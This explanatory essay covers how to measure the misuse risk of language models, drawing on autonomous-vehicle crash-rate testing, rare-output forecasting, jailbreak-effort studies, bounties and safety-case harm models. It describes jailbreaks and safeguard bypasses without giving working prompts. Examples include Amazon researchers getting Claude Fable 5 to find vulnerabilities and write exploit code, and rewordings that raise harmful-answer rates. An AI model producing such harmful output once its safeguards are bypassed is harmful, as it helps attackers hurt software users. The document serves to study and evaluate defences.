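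By 2016, researchers had applied importance sampling to short scenarios such as a single lane change. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, extended it to continuous highway driving. Most simulated drivers behave naturally most of the time, so those decisions have a likelihood ratio of 1. The simulator makes one nearby driver more likely to do something dangerous only at critical moments. Changing one driver's behavior covers most serious crashes, because about 91.5% of American traffic deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

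Feng and colleagues got the natural frequencies from recordings of everyday driving in Michigan. They kept only fast highway driving in daylight on dry roads, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They then counted how often drivers in a given position chose each of 33 manoeuvres, such as changing lane or braking at a certain rate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had failed at this because nearly all the training data came from moments when no crash was possible. The researchers discarded those moments and trained on the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car being tested then crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives,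 about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After the results were weighted to correct for the added danger, the estimated crash rate matched the natural one, and the test needed about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million.

They also showed that a test can find more crashes yet give a worse estimate. When they trained the network on data from its own current behaviour, the raw crash rate rose during training, but the weighted estimate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule.

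### Checking a published crash rate

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They measured behavioural safety, which is how safely a car acts around other road users when its equipment is working. The program passed 6 of 14 set situations. In simulated traffic, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

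The estimate comes from about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. At critical moments, the simulator multiplied the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre by 3,000, up to a maximum of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere. Liu and colleagues then weighted the crashes by P(x)/q(x).

The crash rate covers only part of what could go wrong on a road. The program received the exact positions of other vehicles, so it couldn't crash by failing to detect one. The conditions were also easy, with a 30 mph speed limit, daylight and no rain. Liu and colleagues excluded laps on which the car got stuck or the simulation behaved abnormally, so the crash rate doesn't measure how serious faults like getting stuck are. They found that the car got stuck at a small roundabout, a fault that Autoware's developers later fixed.

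The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This match is only somewhat reassuring, because Liu and colleagues had adjusted the drivers' errors to fit those records. The comparison with human drivers may also be somewhat unfair to Autoware, since the simulation counts impacts below 5 mph and drivers often don't report minor bumps. But neither problem could plausibly explain a thousandfold difference in crash rates. Ordinary simulated driving would also have quickly revealed that the car crashes about every 330 miles. Acceleration matters much more for a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver, and the simulator's accuracy matters more for such a car too.

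Zhao and colleagues explain why running more simulations can't correct an inaccurate simulator. In their invented example, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 in simulation (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated situations raises the confidence to 91%, and they reach 95% only by improving the simulator. This comparison is much less useful for crashes, because 500 situations on the road would usually contain none.

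Crash records covering many years can help check whether a simulation is realistic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) simulated a real roundabout and got 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in the actual data. The types and severity of the simulated crashes also matched police reports.

### Why the weights don't work for hostile use

In the cut-in example, the estimated crash rate is correct only if abrupt cut-ins really are 1 in 10,000 encounters. If they were 1 in 1,000, the crash rate would be ten times higher, but the 1,000 simulated encounters would look the same. The simulation shows how the car responds to an abrupt cut-in, but the tester has to learn from real traffic how often abrupt cut-ins happen.

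Vehicle testers have good records of real driving to work from. For example, *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from the largest study of everyday driving so that they represent real conditions and also cover high-risk ones. Nobody has an equivalent record of future attacks on language models, since jailbreak logs show only what past attackers tried.

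These simulators weight each dangerous manoeuvre so that it counts only as much as it would in ordinary traffic, so their dangerous drivers do not model hostile use. Official crash statistics also generally exclude deliberate collisions, so a simulator calibrated to them has almost no attackers in its simulated ordinary traffic.

A tester could leave out the weights and report the raw crash rate. In the cut-in example, that would be 5%, because the tester made half the encounters abrupt cut-ins. An attacker who made every encounter an abrupt cut-in would get 10%, and one who knew a worse manoeuvre could get a higher rate. The raw rate therefore depends on the tester's choice of attacks, just as a jailbreak success rate does.

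### How to forecast failures that haven't happened

A single refusal doesn't show whether a request has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

They begin with a sample of, say, 1,000 queries, and calculate the elicitation probability p for each. They then convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

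ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, one in a hundred about −1.5, and one half about 0.4. The conversion is useful because the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then near the top

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, and Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they find the score that only one query in n should exceed. Setting S equal to 1/n gives

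ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Reversing the conversion then gives the elicitation probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If the fitted line puts the top 1% of queries above −2.5 and the top 0.1% above −2.0, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the highest expected score.

| Number of queries | Forecast score of the riskiest query | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
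| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful replies. But a million queries are forecast to include one that would get a harmful reply about one in every five times it was sent.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, becomes a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but don't prove that it applies to every model and behaviour.

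### How accurate the forecasts are

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests about each substance. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the score of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

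Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because a low forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts also improved with larger samples, and 86% of those that predicted from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

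The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. Many of these errors would matter little in practice, because the probabilities themselves were tiny.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence to save computing time, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. These forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half. A forecast for billions of queries is hard to check, and the experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most.

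Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results with prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

This happened even though they had randomly divided the prompts into a small test set and a larger set representing later use, so both came from the same distribution. One possible reason is that the scores don't follow a straight line far enough. Another is that the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the smaller one lacks. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts can be reliable.

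Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast, training it so that its highest scores in a large set of prompts fall on the line extrapolated from a small set. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. The method could make forecasts more reliable for known kinds of attack if the large training set includes them, but that set can't include jailbreaks that haven't been invented.

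### Cheaper estimates for a single query

Measuring a small elicitation probability by sending the same query repeatedly can take thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply. When it produced 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

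Their more efficient method uses importance sampling on the model's replies. They create an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes, which makes harmful replies more common. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This method required 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

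The weights are reliable here because the developer can calculate both probabilities from the models. A vehicle tester has to estimate P from recordings because it describes other people's driving. For a language model, P describes the model's own replies to a fixed query, and an attacker can change it only by changing the query. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful.

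*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to events as rare as one in a billion. Yang and colleagues train the altered model to make the event more likely while limiting how far it departs from the original. For one family of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computing used for training. They tested it on two small models, GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, because checking the estimates takes so much computing. The tester has to supply the query, which can be a jailbreak, and Yang and colleagues distinguish their work from the search for inputs that cause failures.

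That search matters because small changes of wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. With the most successful rewrite, the chance was 19% per attempt, so five attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A precise estimate for the original request would have been almost useless for predicting the risk from someone who found that rewrite.

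Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But they pooled the rewrites and split them at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Most of the unseen queries were therefore rewordings of requests already used to make the forecast.

### Which hostile uses the forecasts still cover

Both forecasts rely on the assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and limit their misuse experiments to "non-adaptive adversaries". They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries in response to the model. In their experiments, the model that wrote the requests was never given the replies.

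This still covers a good deal of hostile use. Many people might ask for the same dangerous information in their own words, without learning from each other. A developer with a representative sample of their requests could forecast what would happen if a hundred times as many people tried. The total risk can be high even if no single request is very risky.

The forecasts can also cover an automated attacker that keeps generating prompts in the same way. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between two such attackers, one of which wrote better prompts but cost more to run. The forecasts were right about which attacker would be more effective for a given budget 63% of the time, slightly better than the 54% from always choosing the same attacker. When the two attackers' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

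Someone who repeats the same request is even easier to predict, because the elicitation probability stays constant. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 samples to forecast the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. They fitted a distribution to the success probabilities to account for some requests being easier than others. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. A developer who has seen a published jailbreak could make similar forecasts for people who copy it.

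The forecasts stop applying when attackers learn from the replies. In the table's example, going from a 0.06% to a 6.6% elicitation probability takes 100 times as many queries, because each query is an independent draw. An attacker who keeps the most promising prompt and varies it could reach 6.6% with far fewer queries. Later prompts then depend on earlier replies, so they no longer come from the distribution the developer sampled.

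Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live queries, which would make it less sensitive to such changes. If an attacker's prompts gradually got closer to success, the developer could see the scores rise before any harmful reply appeared. But an attacker who had developed a jailbreak on another model could succeed on the first attempt, leaving the developer no earlier queries to detect.

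## What can be measured in place of a failure rate?

An attacker who needs only one working input will often find one eventually, so government testers and developers have begun to measure how much work that takes. They also examine how much help a jailbreak gives the attacker, whether the attacker could have got that help elsewhere, how quickly the developer can block the jailbreak, and how many harmless requests the safeguards stop.

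### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published the best-known results on attacker effort in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks that get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, and they have found one in every system they have tested.

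A pass-or-fail test would therefore show no progress, but the time needed to break each system does. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

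The institute gives only one time for each system. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same every minute, these two times would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Skilled searching is less random than that, so the real uncertainty is probably much smaller. A known trick also stopped working, which is more convincing evidence of progress.

Progress is also uneven. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the institute's testers needed 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and the institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company has put into its defences. The time needed to break a model therefore applies only to the system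 and kind of request tested.

Only the person who discovers a universal jailbreak has to spend the 7 hours, because others can copy it. Better tools can also shorten the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A result from before such a tool existed may greatly overstate the human effort needed afterwards.

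Attackers can also avoid the effort by using another model that is equally capable but less well defended. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading models may therefore only delay misuse, but the institute points out that defenders can use the delay to prepare.

### Bounties and classifier tests

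A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic ran one before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.

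By the 3/n rule, people like the bounty's participants would find fewer than 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. But the rule assumes that the hours were independent, and they probably were not. If a hundred people each give up after ten hours, they have searched for 1,000 hours in total, but none of them could have found an attack that takes 50 hours to develop.

The searchers' skill matters too. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief initial test, according to the same announcement. Far more people can also search after a release. Anthropic later said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a million of just 100 million users spent ten hours each looking for a jailbreak, they would match the hours spent in the whole bounty.

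A bounty also misses anyone who would rather use a jailbreak or sell it elsewhere. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the developer also buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what an amateur attacker might pay. The market price would then be another measure of how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

Bounty results can differ widely depending on which jailbreaks count. 0DIN, which runs a rival programme and sells security services, reported that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

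People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak worked. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek on examples that a researcher had published as harmful output from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already publicly available.

Anthropic also published tests of the classifiers. With them on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. An outside partner then sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and using 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them, which is a good result, but only against fixed attacks.

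A harder test gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and let it restart or go back a step whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. However, most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

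### What a jailbreak unlocks and what blocking it costs

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by breadth. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

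Breadth measures how widely a single technique works, but not how much damage each use can do. A narrow jailbreak could still expose one critical flaw in software that every bank uses. Several jailbreaks together could cover most of what a criminal needs, even if none is universal.

The definition of "universal" also varies. Clymer and colleagues require a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute uses the word for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. Clymer and colleagues' stricter definition therefore makes it easier to claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

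The help a jailbreak gives beyond existing tools, often called uplift, is closer to what matters for harm. To measure it, testers give the same task to weaker models, ordinary software or people with a search engine. The result can go out of date when somebody releases a better tool. It also depends on the user, since instructions that save an expert an hour might let a beginner do something they otherwise couldn't.

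Developers can measure how long they take to block a jailbreak after somebody reports it. The time from its first use to that report is harder to measure, because people may keep a working jailbreak secret for months. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, even for business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. If it recognises an attack more than 30 days after it happened, few records may remain.

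As with attack success rates, a model that refused every request would do well on all these measures, so testers also need to count wrongly blocked requests. Fable 5's safeguards passed a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken one. Most of the blocks could still be mistakes. If the safeguards intervened in 5% of sessions and only 0.1% of sessions were hostile, at least 98% of the affected sessions would be harmless.

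The average also hides large differences between users. At launch, Fable 5 passed on most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist lost much of the benefit of the new model, while a novelist might never have noticed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users should see far fewer interruptions when they ask about symptoms or lab results. Outsiders would also need to know how much easier the update made biological misuse to judge whether it was worthwhile.

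### From attacker effort to expected harm

Hours of effort don't show how much harm the safeguards prevent. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could estimate this as part of a safety case. The argument concerns novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. These novices have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

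Experts first write harmful requests that represent what such a person would need to ask. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

The developer lets the red team keep its accounts during this test, because repeated bans would leave the team less time to search for jailbreaks. Whenever the system would have banned someone, the developer instead adds the time needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

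The next step is to estimate the harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year and D the average damage from a successful one. Let w(t) be the share of attackers willing to spend time t, and p(t) their chance of success after that time. The expected annual harm is

R = a × D × Σ w(t) × p(t)

The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

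Safeguards enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker with unrestricted access makes Q useful requests per day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but more slowly. Some will run out of time or patience before they succeed.

In an invented example, attackers make 10 attempts a year, each of which would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Four-fifths of the attackers spend 30 days on the project and the rest spend 120. Without safeguards, an attacker makes one request a day. Safeguards add three days to each request, so work that took 30 days takes 120, and 30 days of work achieves as much as 7.5 days would without them. The success rates in the table are assumed.

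| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 120 days | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.05% | 0.5% | 14 |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 180 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 28 |

The unprotected model adds 166 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 14. If somebody published a universal jailbreak and E(r) fell to almost zero, the total expected deaths per year would rise from 28 towards 180. Each month at the higher rate would add about 13 expected deaths, so the estimate depends on the speed of repair.

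The same calculation applies to the 40-fold rise in expert effort. Someone as skilled as the institute's expert, working eight hours a day, would spend less than 1% of a 120-day project on a 7-hour search. The safeguards would barely slow that person down unless the developer noticed and intervened, but the institute expects novices to take far longer to develop a similar attack.

The red team measures only E(r). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without the model. The number of attempts and the damage are probably the least reliable estimates, because large-scale attacks are too rare to provide good data. The estimated harm is proportional to both, so underestimating either by a factor of ten makes it ten times too low. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

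Clymer and colleagues try to compensate by making the test harsher than reality. They say red-team members should be more skilled than novices, earn large bonuses for success, and be free to start with the easiest requests. This is sensible for the inputs the test can measure. But choosing the most pessimistic value for every other input could make almost any model look too dangerous to release, and they warn about such false alarms.

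The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a continuous signal of risk. The developer keeps testing after release, for example through a bounty, and has one month to respond if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly and the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. That simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, although a widely publicised one might well attract more attackers.

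The argument is weakest when an attacker can cause serious harm with only a few requests. An attacker who needs months of help gives the developer time to respond, but someone looking for a single software flaw might need only one good answer. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast attacks as an open problem. Their calculation also excludes organised criminals and state groups, which have more skill and money than novices.

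### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

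Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models.

The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

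In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through others. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company's unwillingness to address the problem, which the official said had damaged trust.

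There is a reasonable argument for concern. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model, and only safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. A bypass that came to light within three days of release might be the first of many. A foreign intelligence service would have more skill and patience than most bounty hunters, and no reason to report what it found.

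In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that this bypass was narrow and exposed nothing new, and said that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. But it argued that a rule of recalling any model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

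It later supported the argument with tests showing that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the one exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. They are weaker evidence about what else the same bypass could have produced. To test that, researchers would need vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find, because weaker models can find easy ones too.

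Many security experts sided with Anthropic. The company asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, she concluded that the technique gave access to work that defenders need to do every day. She thought the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defence. Her view should be treated with some caution because Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, but others reached similar views.

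Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that other models were already finding flaws and producing working exploits. Alex Stamos, the letter's organiser and a former security chief at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

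Others objected to the form of the order. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic disables new models after government calls them a national security concern*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that targeted controls on model access could be legitimate but called such a broad restriction "highly questionable". But the Defense Department's chief information officer publicly supported the action. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain it, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said that the law did not require them to.

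On June 30 the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

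Moussouris was therefore too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right about the drawback, since the new classifier wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, which attackers can retry or vary.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, soon after restoring access. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

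- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
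- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, scores 0.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

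Under that rule, the score for the Fable 5 bypass would have depended on its capability gain. Moussouris described the technique as simple, so it would probably have scored highly for ease and discoverability. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was only informational. Someone who believed that the same technique could reach Mythos 5's full abilities would give it a much higher score. Scoring the bypass would show that the two sides disagree about capability gain, but they would still need better tests to settle the question.

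Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. It would be at level 0 today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

This is sensible for an old flaw that most organisations have fixed. It is less reassuring when the baseline moves because other companies have released more dangerous models. If five developers released equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them would add little to what the other four already offered. Each developer could correctly report a small capability gain, even though the five releases together had made attacks much easier. A regulator would also need to compare attackers' abilities with what they were before the releases.

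Adding the scores is also a rough way to combine them. A small capability gain that scores high on the other three axes could outrank an expert-level gain from a narrow, difficult and secret technique, even though the expert-level gain might be all a capable criminal group needs. Assessors can correct for this by raising the level, and Anthropic lists a severe new flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so. But the result then depends on the assessors' judgement, and in a company's own assessments they work for the developer.

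### The same evidence judged by a crash rate

Suppose a regulator had judged Fable 5 only by the harm recorded in use, as if it were a robotaxi. On June 12, the model had been available for three days and Anthropic knew of no harm from a jailbreak. If people had completed 100 million sessions by then, the 3/n rule would have put the rate of harm below 3 in 100 million. The regulator would have excluded the failures in Amazon's tests, because researchers had caused them on purpose, and so would have had no grounds to suspend the model.

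Leaving Fable 5 available would have been reasonable on the published evidence. But the regulator would have made the same decision even if the bypass had given everyone the full abilities of Mythos 5, because three days might be too short for anyone to use them and be caught. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas a company may not discover a break-in for months, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

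The regulator would also have had no reason to ask for the new classifier. Recorded harm was already zero before Anthropic introduced it, so the only measurable change would have been the extra interruptions for programmers.

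## Can hostile use have stable statistics after all?

Insurers sell cover against burglary, payment fraud, cyberattacks and terrorism. To price it, they use records of past harm to estimate how often each will happen and how much it will cost. If these estimates are good enough to run a business on, the distinction between chance and adversaries may be less sharp than it has seemed so far.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 homes and burglars break into 1% of them each year on average. Burglars look for weak locks and empty houses, so they choose situations in which the defences fail. But if they act separately, the yearly count will stay close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. The insurer doesn't need to know which homes they will pick, because the count already includes the effect of their search, just as a robotaxi's crash count includes the effect of drunk drivers.

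A failure rate measured without attackers is misleading when attackers are present. Testers can instead measure the rate with attackers present, and use it to predict next year's rate if next year's attackers are about as good at finding failures as this year's. In principle, a developer could count the harm from misuse of its model in the same way.

### What cyber insurers have seen

Cyber insurance is the closest existing test of this idea. Insurers track its loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) summarises figures from American state regulators and the insurer Chubb. The totals for 2024 and the claims per 1,000 policies are calculated here from its growth rates.

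| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | 48.7% | 53% |
| Claims | about 47,000 | 56,323 |
| Policies | about 4.4 million | 5.84 million |
| Claims per 1,000 policies | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| Chubb, large companies: claims per 100 policies | 15 | 10 |
| Chubb, large companies: average claim | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |

These numbers are fairly steady for a crime whose perpetrators adapt. Claims per policy fell by about a tenth, perhaps only because most of the new policies were small additions to other business insurance. Among Chubb's large customers, claims became rarer but twice as expensive, so the expected cost per policy rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. An insurer can survive an error of that size by charging more the following year.

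Bigger shifts do happen. According to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), the loss ratio had last been above 50% during the pandemic, when criminals greatly increased their use of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers had to raise prices quickly in 2021. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that prices have since fallen for eight quarters in a row, and that warnings about AI from JPMorgan's chief executive had not reversed the trend by October 2026. But falling prices are only weak evidence of a stable risk, because prices also depend on how much business insurers want.

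The loss ratio also leaves out much of the danger. In *Cyber insurance unpacked*, Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) explain that cyberattacks are not the stable risks that traditional actuarial models assume. Insurers therefore add scenario analysis, in which they imagine an event such as a cloud outage and estimate how many customers would claim at once. They worry more about one event that hits thousands of policyholders together than about ordinary ransomware. Many policies exclude terrorism, attacks by states and failures of widely shared systems.

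Insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses, mainly because companies don't buy it. But the exclusions matter for anyone who wants to copy the method, because the steady figures describe only the risks that insurers agreed to cover.

### How terrorism models treat an attacker who waits

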